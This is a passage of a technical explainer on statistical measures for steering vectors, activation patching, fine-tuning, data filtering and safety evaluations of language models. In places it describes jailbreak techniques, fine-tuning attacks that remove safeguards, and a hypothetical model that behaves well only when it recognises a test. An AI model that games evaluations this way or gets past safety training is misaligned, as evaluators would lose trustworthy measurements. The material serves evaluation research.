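The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison. For repetition, Gemma-2-2B has a gain of 0.294 and its instruction-trained version 0.275, so the base model looks slightly more sensitive. To convert a gain to a slope in probability, we multiply it by p(1 − p). If we take the reported baseline tendencies to repeat, 86% and 68%, as p, one unit of steering adds about 3.5 percentage points in the base model and 6.0 in the instruction-trained one, because the base model's baseline is already closer to 100%.

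These estimates are also less local than the definition suggests. In one of the study's methods, an intervention of strength α adds α times the activation's existing component along the behaviour's directions. Estimates from stored curves use a default step of 2, which for this method means comparing a model in which that component is tripled with one in which it is reversed. Wang and colleagues caution against treating the results as exact derivatives. Their main conclusion is about where a model represents a behaviour and doesn't depend on gain. They found that training on example responses moved the behaviour's directions much more than training on preferences did. The effect of training on gain varied with the behaviour and the estimation method.

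### Prompts that move the wrong way

Steering shifts the log-odds in the intended direction on some prompts and in the opposite direction on others, so it does not add the same amount on every prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the second group anti-steerable and reports its share of the test set separately from the average effect, which can hide opposite changes, as it did in the flattery example. For each prompt, it subtracts the logit of the answer without the behaviour from the logit of the answer with it, and checks whether steering raised or lowered this difference.

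Anti-steerable prompts are easier to find with logit differences than with sampled responses. A researcher can read the logits from a single run, so a prompt won't seem to move the wrong way just because the model sampled different words. But in the share of anti-steerable prompts, a fall of 0.01 in the logit difference counts the same as a fall of 5, and either may leave the model's answer unchanged. The baseline for this share is about 50%, because small steps along v and −v have opposite effects, so averaged over many random vectors, about half of all prompts would move each way. A vector with a share near 50% therefore has no consistent direction of effect, even if a few prompts with large changes bring its average effect above zero.

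### Random vectors as the contrast

*Steering the Language Axis* compares a language vector with random vectors of the same length, which had little effect on the model Qwen 3.5-2B. With English prompts and no steering, none of the characters in the model's output were Chinese. A vector meant to make it answer in Chinese raised the share to 99.4% at one layer, while random vectors raised it to only 2.7%. With Chinese prompts, the share was 89.0% without steering, 0.1% with the language vector and 86.6% with random vectors. The choice of contrast hardly matters here, since the language vector's effect is −88.9 points compared with no steering and −86.5 compared with random vectors. It matters more for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, where random vectors also caused some language switching in the late layers.

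A steering vector needs to be compared with several random vectors, because some random vectors will affect the behaviour by chance. *Playing Devil's Advocate* used ten and plotted the spread of their effects at each dose. A steering vector that was no better than random would still have a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten, so a test at the conventional 5% level needs at least 19 random vectors.

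Random vectors may also be too weak a control. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, as in both of these models, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the language direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, and to most other directions the model uses. It may therefore have little effect on the later layers. Yang and colleagues use a stricter control. They normally build a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. For the control, they first shuffle the examples between the two groups, which gives a vector made from real activations but unrelated to the concept.

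### Activation patching and its outcomes

Researchers who want to know which part of a model produces a behaviour often use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made an early systematic comparison of ways to do this, using models that are small and old by current standards. They describe three runs. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The corrupted run uses a prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark.

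The outcome can be the probability of "Paris", the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", or the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another name for relative entropy, between the clean run's whole output distribution and the current one. Researchers often normalise the logit difference (LD) to give the share of the effect that patching restores:

share restored = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

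Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, and the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. The table normalises all three outcomes the same way.

| Logit difference after patching | Share restored, logit difference | Share restored, probability | Share restored, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25% | 10% | 48% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 98% |

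A component that restores half of the effect as measured by KL divergence may restore only a tenth of it as measured by probability. KL divergence heavily penalises a model that is confidently wrong, so the first small increase in the correct answer's probability reduces the divergence a lot.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, mainly because probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. In one task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. Earlier research had found two attention heads that make the model worse at this. In the corrupted run, the probability of the original name was only 3%, so patching in a harmful head could lower it by three points at most. One of the two heads lowered it by 2.2 points, too little to meet their detection threshold. When they corrupted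 the prompt more thoroughly, the probability fell to 0.05%, and measuring probability missed both heads, but the logit difference still revealed them. The same problem arises in safety tests when a model rarely misbehaves, since no intervention can lower the rate by many percentage points.

The logit difference is also unaffected by a head that raises the scores of all names equally, which is useful for studying why the model outputs one name rather than another. Its main drawback is that it needs two specific answers to compare. A researcher studying deception over a long conversation may have no such pair and will have to count episodes of deception instead.

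The choice of contrast also affects the results of patching. Instead of swapping key words, such as one landmark for another, some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the model's representation of those words. For factual questions, Zhang and Nanda found that noise gave peak effects two to five times as high as swapping did. They prefer swapping because noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

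### Restoring, removing and compensation

Putting a component's clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour in that setting, while removing it from a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. In the Qwen experiments, *Steering the Language Axis* reports that adding the English direction in the middle layers switched Chinese output to English, but removing the Chinese signal along that axis in the early and middle layers left the output as Chinese as before. Removal had a large effect only at the last layer, where it lowered the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%.

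When removing a component has little effect, one possible explanation is that later layers, which read the output of earlier ones, restored what was removed. Suppose the logit difference for the correct answer is 5, of which one head contributes 3. A later head could supply the same information but is inactive when the first head has already supplied it. If a researcher removes the first head, the later one becomes active and contributes 2, so the logit difference falls only to 4. With two possible answers, the probability of the correct one falls from 99.3% to 98.2%, which makes the first head look almost irrelevant. Removing only the later head has no effect, because it contributes nothing while the first head is intact.

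In Pearl's terms, removing the first head has a direct effect of −3 on the logit difference and an indirect effect of +2 through the later head, for a total effect of −1. A researcher can isolate the direct effect by removing the first head while holding all later components at the values they had in the original run. Removing both heads together also lowers the logit difference by 3. The total effect is the right measure for someone who plans to delete the head, while the direct effect is better for explaining how the unmodified model works.

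Compensation can occur even without a backup head, because models rescale the final activation to a standard size before computing the logits. If removing a component shrinks the activation, this rescaling enlarges the contributions of the remaining components.

Components interact, so their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and compared each group's effect with the sum of its layers' individual effects. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the peak joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the peak of the sums. They suggest that the layers may compute something together, or that restoring a whole group stops corrupted information from re-entering between its layers. A developer looking for the source of a behaviour should therefore test groups of components as well as single ones.

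Dutta and colleagues show that steering can make a model worse if a developer chooses where to steer without a causal test. They wanted to improve models' maths by steering the attention heads that distinguish problems the model gets right from problems it gets wrong. An older method picks the heads from which a simple classifier can best predict success. Steering those heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 40.8% to 23.6%, and Qwen3-4B's from 53.8% to 30.6%. Dutta and colleagues instead chose heads by estimating how far each would push the model's first word towards words that usually begin a correct answer. Their method raised accuracy on another set of problems by an average of 16 points across three models. The accuracy test measures the total effect, but the estimate covers only the direct path from head to output, so it can't detect compensation by the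 layers between.

### Side effects

Ong and colleagues recorded the side effects of steering in a matrix. Each row is a behaviour they steered, and each column is one of the 67 behaviours they scored. They steered at five doses within the range that didn't ruin the text, and had a language model score every response from 1 to 4 on every behaviour. Each entry is the slope of the score against dose, averaged over 96 prompts. To compare vectors with different usable ranges, they multiplied the slope by the width of the range. This took about 128,000 responses for each of the three models.

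Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for every steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007. These figures are from a sweep across the full usable range of doses. Scores changed almost linearly with dose, so a developer who uses a tenth of that range should expect about a tenth of the change. An average change of 0.2 points is also hard to interpret as a risk, because it could mean that every response changed slightly or that one in ten changed by two points. The second would be much more worrying for a behaviour such as helping with harmful requests.

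Many side effects were not mutual. Where steering each of two behaviours significantly affected the other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Developers sometimes try to predict side effects from the angle between two steering vectors, but this can't work for such pairs because the angle is the same whichever vector comes first. Angle-based measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A small overlap with the direction for refusing requests was not evidence that a vector left refusals unchanged. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by modelling how a vector's influence passes through later layers. Their method correctly predicted the direction of major side effects in 68% to 78%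 of cases.

The matrix shows what a vector changes, but not whether the intended effect outweighs the side effects. Yang and colleagues plotted the target effect against a composite of side effects at each dose, for 23 methods on two Gemma models. The composite includes fluency, knowledge, reasoning, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They compared activation steering with a simple alternative, in which a language model writes an instruction to add to the prompt. No steering method expressed the target concepts more strongly than this alternative without also causing larger side effects. On the larger model, the method A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale of 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. These results depend on how the side effects were weighted, and a developer who cares mostly about jailbreaks should look at the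 jailbreak results alone. The study also tested only concepts for a model to express, so the comparison may not apply to suppressing misbehaviour.

They also found that the target effect often persisted when the prompts were in a different language, but the side effects tended to get worse. A steering vector that stays within a limit on capability loss in English may therefore exceed it in Korean.

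Tests of single responses can also miss drawbacks that appear later in a task. Cai and colleagues tested whether agents chose correctly between calling a tool, asking for missing information and declining. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method scored 42.0% on the first decision, slightly above the 40.5% for prompting. After the user's follow-up, the steering method scored 16.25% and prompting scored 24.5%.

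## Measuring the effect of fine-tuning and data filtering

Setting the steering strength to zero restores the original model, so a developer can compare the model with and without steering and know that nothing else differs. Comparing models that were trained differently doesn't give the same assurance. A fine-tuned model has learned from new examples, but the extra training can also change its behaviour regardless of what those examples contain. A model trained on filtered data hasn't seen the removed documents, and it may also have seen fewer distinct documents overall. To isolate the effect of one of these changes, an evaluator needs a control model that has undergone the others.

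### Choosing a control model

| Intervention | Contrast | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The untouched model | Everything the extra training did |
| Fine-tuning | A model trained equally long on neutral data | What these particular examples did |
| Filtering | A model trained on the unfiltered data | Everything the filter did |
| Filtering | A model that lost the same amount of data at random | The loss of these particular documents |

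Suppose an untouched model misbehaves in 20% of test episodes, a copy fine-tuned on neutral data in 16%, and a copy fine-tuned on examples of honesty in 9%. Fine-tuning on honesty lowered misbehaviour by 11 percentage points, but neutral data lowered it by 4, so only 7 points are due to the content of the examples. A developer deciding which model to release needs the 11-point effect, while a researcher who wants to know whether examples of honesty make models honest needs the 7-point effect.

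Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) trained such controls in *One Risk Down, Another Up*. They studied 32 models modified to lower one risk, such as harmful content, social bias or leaks of private data, and measured how the other risks changed. In four cases where another risk had risen, they also fine-tuned the original model on school maths problems, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the defence. The table shows two of these cases. The behaviour is misuse, the share of harmful instructions that the model doesn't refuse. The defences are NPO, a method for making a model unlearn private data, and Task Vector, which reduces bias by adding or subtracting weight changes learned in separate training.

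| Defence and model | Untouched | Maths control | Defended | Risk ratio against untouched | Risk ratio against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Llama-3.2-1B | 37.1% | 35.0% | 50.2% | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| Task Vector, Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 22.8% | 29.7% | 1.56 | 1.30 |

The ranking by risk ratio reverses depending on the baseline. Task Vector has the worse side effect when compared with the untouched model, but NPO does when compared with the maths-trained control. This is because maths training alone raised misuse in Gemma and slightly lowered it in Llama. About a third of Gemma's increase in misuse under Task Vector could therefore have come from any training of that length.

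Maths problems may not be a neutral choice, though. Their worked solutions contain no refusals, so training on them could make a model more likely to comply. An evaluator can check this by training controls on two or three unrelated datasets and comparing how often they comply.

The largest example of data filtering is a study of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and filtered out text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training stage and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. They trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data, so that every model was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

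Keeping training length equal removes one difference between the models, but it means the filtered models train on some documents twice. If the removed documents were of average length, about a twelfth of the training text was repeated. Removing the same share of documents at random, and repeating the rest in the same way, would control for this. With so little repetition, the correction would probably be small, and it would require a full training run.

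A bigger concern is that a crude filter also removes harmless text on the same subject. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which included words such as "pathogen". In the final stage, their weaker filter used a classifier to review the flagged documents and replaced those it rejected with harmless documents containing the same terms. This kept the amount of scientific text similar, so a comparison with the unfiltered model comes closer to isolating the effect of losing dangerous material. Random removal would not achieve that, because it would mostly remove text unrelated to biology.

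### Many prompts and one training run

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, therefore define the effect of training as an average over this randomness:

effect = (E[c(U(x; ξ))] − c(x)) / h.

Here x is the model before training, U(x; ξ) is the model after training with random choices ξ, c is a test score, E is the average over ξ, and h is the amount of training. A single training run gives only one draw of ξ, however many prompts the evaluator then uses.

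Suppose repeated runs of the same fine-tuning produce models whose misbehaviour rates have a standard deviation of σ. With R treated runs and R control runs, n independent prompts for each, and a typical rate of p, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly

(2/R) × (σ² + p(1 − p)/n).

Adding prompts shrinks only the last term. If σ is four percentage points and p is 10%, one run of each kind with 10,000 prompts gives a standard error of 5.67 points. Using a million prompts would lower it only to 5.66 points, but using five runs of each kind with 10,000 prompts would lower it to 2.5. A six-point reduction would be just statistically significant in the third design, but not in the first two.

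Meng and colleagues evaluated each model five times, varying only the random seed for choosing words. Of the 166 comparisons they kept for their summary, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change in a risk that the defence did not target. That percentage describes differences between particular pairs of models. In one pair, NPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on a stereotype test from 59.0% to 59.9%, with a standard deviation across seeds of only about 0.1 points. The two models clearly differ on this test, but another run of NPO might have changed the error rate by as much in the other direction.

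A developer who has already trained a model and wants to know whether it is safer than its predecessor can treat both models as fixed and use all the evaluation resources to test more prompts. A developer choosing a training method for the next model, or a researcher claiming that a method has some side effect, needs several training runs. These could be runs of a smaller model, or runs that share the compute-intensive main stage and differ only in a later one, though neither option shows how results would vary across full training runs.

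If a developer trains five models and keeps the one with the lowest measured rate of misbehaviour, that measurement will also underestimate the model's true rate, for the same reason as in circular analysis. The developer needs to test the chosen model on a fresh set of cases.

### Training results on three scales

The next table gives both rates and the recomputed effects for several published results. The first two rows are from Tice and colleagues' filtering study, and the rest use Meng and colleagues' scores. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and Safe Unlearning trains a model to forget harmful ones.

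| Intervention | Behaviour | p0 | p1 | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out text about AI | Misaligned answers, article questions | 45% | 31% | −14 points | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Filtering out text about AI | Misaligned answers, textbook questions | 40% | 22% | −18 points | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-1B | Agreeing with stereotypes | 75.0% | 29.1% | −45.9 points | 0.39 | 0.14 |
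| Task Vector, Llama-3.1-8B | Answering requests for private data | 46.2% | 77.7% | +31.5 points | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Safe Unlearning, Gemma-2-2B | Answering requests for private data | 2.36% | 31.21% | +28.9 points | 13.2 | 18.8 |
| NPO, Gemma-2-2B | Answering questions that assume a stereotype | 0.21% | 0.84% | +0.63 points | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Task Vector and Safe Unlearning added similar numbers of unsafe answers per hundred requests, so by that count they were about equally harmful. Their ratios are far apart because Gemma almost always refused such requests before Safe Unlearning, while Llama answered nearly half of them even before Task Vector. Measured by how much of an existing safeguard the training destroyed, Safe Unlearning did much more damage.

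NPO, in the last row, has nearly the same odds ratio as Task Vector, although it added 0.63 points and Task Vector added 31.5. A reader who saw only the odds ratios couldn't tell which method had changed the model's behaviour in a third of cases.

Multiple-choice tests add a complication, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a test of biology related to weapons with four options per question, and trained their unfiltered model until it passed 50% on the public version. Suppose filtering lowered such a score to 30%. The raw risk ratio is 0.6. But if a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

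p = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (p − 0.25)/0.75.

Knowledge then fell from 33.3% to 6.7%, a ratio of 0.2. (This is Cheng's formula again, with guessing as the background cause.)

The correction is accurate only if the assumption about guessing is correct. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so a model could score 50% with very little knowledge of biology. To address this, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and they made a second version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the second version, the filtered models scored at chance.

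### Relative change from a low baseline

Meng and colleagues report side effects as a relative change rate:

relative change = (p1 − p0) / max(p0, 0.001) × 100%.

This measure is the risk ratio minus one, apart from the floor of 0.001. By this measure, the rise from 0.21% to 0.84% in the last row of the table is a 300% increase. The scores for this behaviour are all multiples of 1/475, which suggests 95 prompts with five responses each. The 300% would then come from one unsafe response before the defence and four after it.

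The floor prevents division by zero, but it also determines the result when the baseline is zero. One publicly released model answered none of the stereotype questions before a defence against privacy leaks was applied and 10.3% of them afterwards. That is an increase of 10,300% with a floor of 0.001, but it would be 1,030% with an equally defensible floor of 0.01. The difference of 10.3 percentage points doesn't depend on the floor.

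Meng and colleagues recognise the problem. They publish the underlying scores, and their summary figures leave out the 26 of 192 comparisons in which the baseline was at most 5% and the change was below five points. This rule removes misleading percentages, but it would also remove a rise from 0% to 4.9%, which could be serious if the behaviour were leaking customers' data. Reporting both rates would neither exaggerate such a change nor discard it.

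A relative change also needs a meaningful zero, which some scores lack. One of the nine risks in the study is a model's disagreement with people about privacy, calculated as (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the model's judgements and theirs. Debiasing raised this score in Llama-3.2-1B from 0.321 to 0.436, an increase of 36%. The correlation itself fell from 0.36 to 0.13, a decrease of 64%. Neither score is a proportion of cases, so an odds ratio would be meaningless.

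Percentages of a change have the same weakness. Meng and colleagues identified between 52 and 165 neurons per case that seemed to push two risks in opposite directions, and repeated the defence with the weights of those neurons frozen. They report that this prevented 63% of NPO's effect on misuse and 100% of the small rise in stereotype errors described earlier. But freezing lowered misuse by 8.3 points and stereotype errors by 0.9.

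The choice of test can matter more than the choice of scale. Mistral-7B never answered direct requests for private data, before or after Safe Unlearning, so this test shows no effect on any scale. In another test, the researchers gave the model examples of names with email addresses and asked for someone else's address. The share of correct addresses rose from 33.8% before Safe Unlearning to 54.1% after it.

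### When training changes whether a model recognises a test

A model may behave better when it treats a situation as a test. If training makes it more likely to treat situations as tests, its test results will improve even if its behaviour in real use stays the same.

In an invented example, half of the test cases are blatant traps and half are subtle. The model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Otherwise, it misbehaves in 40% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones. Before fine-tuning, the model recognises no tests. Fine-tuning teaches it to recognise every blatant trap and changes nothing else.

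| Comparison | Untouched | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test cases | 25% | 5% | −20 points |
| Only cases that the model doesn't take for a test | 25% | 10% | −15 points |
| All cases, with recognition prevented | 25% | 25% | 0 points |

An evaluator who suspects the problem may discard the cases that each model recognised, as in the second row. This removes the blatant traps from the fine-tuned model's results but leaves them in the untouched model's. The two rates then describe different cases, and fine-tuning appears to have removed more than half of the misbehaviour.

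Both the training and the kind of case affect whether the model recognises a case, and the kind of case also affects misbehaviour. If we select cases by whether the model recognised them, we create an association between the training and the kind of case. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Giving both models identical prompts doesn't prevent this association, because the selection happens afterwards.

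Setting recognition to the same value for both models avoids this. An evaluator could remove the clues that reveal a test, or steer the model's activations away from whatever represents being tested. Either method can change the behaviour in other ways, so steering would again need random vectors as a control. The evaluator also has to choose the value. Fine-tuning may make a model behave well only when it recognises a test. The effect is then large with recognition switched on and zero with it switched off. The effect with recognition switched off is more relevant for predicting ordinary use, where inputs presumably look less like a test.

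If nobody can control whether a model recognises a test, evaluators can partly fix the problem by comparing the models only on cases that neither recognised. In the example, this leaves the subtle cases, where both models have a rate of 10%, and correctly shows no effect there. This comparison doesn't measure the effect on the blatant cases, and it requires the evaluator to know when a model has recognised a test. A model may recognise a test without saying so, and training could also change how often it says so.

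The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A filter that removes text about AI systems might also remove descriptions of how people test them. The filtered model could then be worse at recognising tests, and a comparison with the unfiltered model would understate how much the filter had improved its behaviour.

### Searching for unexpected side effects

Rates such as these are available only for behaviours that somebody thought to test. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use language models to look for others. The method has four steps:

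- Researchers sort a large set of prompts into groups with similar content, and both the original and the changed model respond to them at length.
- For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and describes how the two models differ.
- Another language model reads this description together with a new response, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 which model's described behaviour it fits better.
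- A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

An AUC measures the strength of a difference. It is the probability that a random response from one model scores higher than a random response from the other, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the description does not help tell the models apart.

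For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the AUC is the difference measure on another scale. If the trait occurs at rates p1 and p0, a response from the changed model wins with probability p1(1 − p0), and the two tie with probability p1·p0 + (1 − p1)(1 − p0). Adding half the ties to the wins gives

AUC = 1/2 + (p1 − p0)/2.

An AUC of 0.59 is therefore equivalent to a trait becoming 18 percentage points more common. A rise from 0.2% to 0.8% gives an AUC of only 0.503, which this method would be very unlikely to detect. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss rare failures.

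They first checked the method on a model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one group of prompts about other topics revealed the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. They then examined three real changes: training a model on another model's reasoning, editing ten facts in a model's weights, and making a model unlearn Harry Potter. The table shows how many of the proposed differences passed the test, averaged over three audits.

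| Intervention | Prompts about personality (135 groups) | Prompts that may elicit stereotypes (50 groups) | Prompts about misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model often digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, apparently because one of the edited facts concerned Albania's capital. It also justified harm or deception more often. A conventional test with yes-or-no answers to the personality questions found almost no change. The unlearned model more often left answers blank or got facts wrong when completing sentences about particular people and things. Pope and colleagues call that effect mild, but its largest AUC, 0.644, is equivalent to a trait becoming 29 percentage points more common.

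The choice of control matters here as well. The model trained on reasoning stayed on topic, rejected harm and favoured human supervision more than the original did. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these habits from the model that produced the reasoning, which had been trained with human feedback. But the original had been trained only on general text and tended to wander off topic, so training on any orderly set of answers might have produced some of the same differences. A neutral control would help separate these explanations. Repeating the audit three times doesn't help separate them, since each audit examined the same trained models.

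An audit of this kind is best used to decide what to measure next. A description can pass the test because one part is accurate, even if its other claims are wrong. The developer still has to define the suspected behaviour, count it in both models on new prompts, and report the two rates. The search is cheap, at about nine cents per description.

### Fine-tuning's share of a single response

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, ask how much fine-tuning contributed to one particular response. Their measure, called Tuning Contribution or TuCo, requires access to the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning. Each layer of a language model adds a vector to the activation it receives. At each layer of the fine-tuned model, they also compute what the corresponding original layer would have added to the same activation. The original layer's vector is the pre-training part,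 and the rest of what the fine-tuned layer added is the fine-tuning part. They add up each part over all layers, at the last word of the prompt, and calculate

TuCo = |sum of fine-tuning parts| / (|sum of pre-training parts| + |sum of fine-tuning parts|),

where the bars denote the length of a vector. If the pre-training sum has length 30 and the fine-tuning sum has length 10, TuCo is 0.25.

Three kinds of jailbreak, meaning attempts to get round a model's safety training, lowered TuCo in all seven models tested. One translated prompts into languages with little training data, another added a string of characters optimised to defeat the safety training, and the third added many examples of harmful answers. TuCo was also lower for attempts that succeeded than for those that failed, and in Llama 13B it predicted success with an AUC of 0.87. This suggests that jailbreaks work partly by weakening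 the influence of fine-tuning, though a successful attack could also lower TuCo without succeeding for that reason.

Nuti and colleagues have more direct evidence that the fine-tuning part affects behaviour, because they also changed its size. Making it 25% larger in Llama 2 13B increased the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Like steering, this intervention can vary in strength, and an evaluator could measure its effect with any of the formulas based on p1 and p0.

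TuCo doesn't measure an effect on behaviour in that sense. It is never negative, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made a response safer or more dangerous. A large value doesn't mean the original model would have responded differently, because fine-tuning can change the activations a lot without changing the next word. TuCo can also miss changes, since a vector that fine-tuning adds in one layer and subtracts in another cancels out in the sum. It covers all of the fine-tuning, including training in chat style, so a low value on a harmful prompt doesn't show that safety training specifically has failed. TuCo is more useful for finding prompts on which fine-tuning has unusually little influence, which a developer can then test by sampling responses from the original and fine-tuned models.

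### Whether the effect lasts

A safeguard that looks strong immediately after training can disappear when someone trains the model again. To measure how much of the effect remains, an evaluator should give the treated model and its control the same further training, then compare them again. Comparing the treated model only with its earlier version would confuse the loss of the safeguard with changes that the new training would cause in any model.

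How much of a safeguard's effect remains after further training depends on the measure. Suppose the misbehaviour rate is 40% in the control model and 10% in the treated model, and further training lowers these rates to 8% and 2%. The risk difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to six, so four-fifths of the effect seems to have gone. The risk ratio is 0.25 both times, which suggests that the safeguard works as well as before but has less misbehaviour to prevent.

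O'Brien and colleagues compared data filtering with circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. At first, the two methods suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology about equally well. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles could hardly have taught the models about biological weapons, so the circuit-broken models must have kept most of the knowledge.

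Training on biology papers is a harder test because it can teach the missing knowledge from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards resisted. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is still few in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred can easily run more. They expect suitable data to be the main obstacle for attackers. The WMDP datasets and tests, which supplied the text for these attacks, cost over $200,000 to make.

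This result is based on four fine-tuning attacks, two that changed all the weights and two that trained a small set of added weights. The error bars show variation between these attacks, not between training runs of the filtered model.

The comparison also illustrates a theorem by Liu and colleagues. If two models have the same scores now but respond differently to further training, any prediction based only on current scores must be off by at least half the difference between their responses for at least one of them. For example, if further training would raise one model's score by 30 points and leave the other's unchanged, the prediction will be off by at least 15 points for one of them. A measure calculated only from p1 and p0 therefore can't show how durable an effect is.

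To address this, Liu and colleagues give copies of a model four short, standard bouts of training and record how its scores change. In a test on a model family they had not used to develop the method, this reduced the typical prediction error from 1.17 to 0.54 standardised units. They predicted abilities such as maths and coding, so the method may work less well for misbehaviour. On another family, one version of it consistently predicted the wrong direction of change in science scores. Still, most safety evaluations could add a short bout of ordinary further training with few extra resources, and doing so would have exposed the weakness of circuit breaking.

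Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt, which is another weakness and one that further training doesn't reveal. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as readily as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Filtering can therefore have a large and durable effect on what a model can answer unaided but only a small effect on what it can do with a search tool.

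They also doubt that filtering gives lasting protection against undesired tendencies, as opposed to undesired knowledge. Their speculative explanation is that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost anywhere. In their tests of models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content, filtering did not consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning attacks. But Tice and colleagues' results show that filtering can make at least one undesired tendency rarer to begin with. Training the filtered and unfiltered models further on the same data and measuring both rates again would show whether that reduction lasts.

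## Which measure serves which decision

Developers usually evaluate an intervention because they have something to decide, and different decisions need different measures. The table covers four common ones.

| Decision | Quantity needed | What else the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is safe enough to release | The remaining rate p1, with its upper confidence limit | The highest acceptable rate |
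| Which of two interventions to adopt | Expected harm avoided | Number of episodes, severity, side effects |
| What to expect in a new setting | A measure likely to stay the same there | The baseline rate in that setting |
| How an intervention works | A measure that the suspected mechanism would keep constant | Results at more than one baseline |

### Deciding whether to release a model

Suppose a developer won't release a model that misbehaves in more than 1% of episodes. Fine-tuning that lowers the rate from 30% to 1.5% removes 95% of the misbehaviour, but the model still fails. A model that started at 0.4% passes without any intervention. Only p1 matters here, because it is the misbehaviour rate users will face.

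A test only estimates p1, so the developer should compare the 1% limit with the upper confidence bound on p1. If misbehaviour is rare and episodes are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 3/n after no cases in n episodes, 4.7/n after one case and 6.3/n after two. A model that misbehaves in 4 of 1,000 episodes has an estimated rate of 0.4% and an upper bound of about 0.9%, so it passes narrowly. To show that a rate is below one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 episodes with no cases, or 6,300 with two.

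The acceptable rate should depend on how often people will use the model and how bad each case is. Over 10 million episodes, a rate of 0.4% means 40,000 cases. That may be tolerable for flattering remarks, but not for leaked medical records.

p1 is enough on its own only if keeping the model back would mean no misbehaviour at all. If users would otherwise carry on with an older model that misbehaves in 2% of episodes, replacing it with one that misbehaves in 1.5% prevents a case in every 200 episodes, even though the new model fails the 1% limit. The developer is then choosing between two models and needs the difference.

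### Choosing between two interventions

Now suppose that a developer can afford only one of two projects. The first would lower misbehaviour from 1% to 0.5% in a chatbot that handles 10 million episodes a month. The second would lower it from 50% to 40% in a coding agent that handles 100,000. The number of cases prevented is the number of episodes times the difference:

Chatbot: 10,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000

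Coding agent: 100,000 × 0.10 = 10,000

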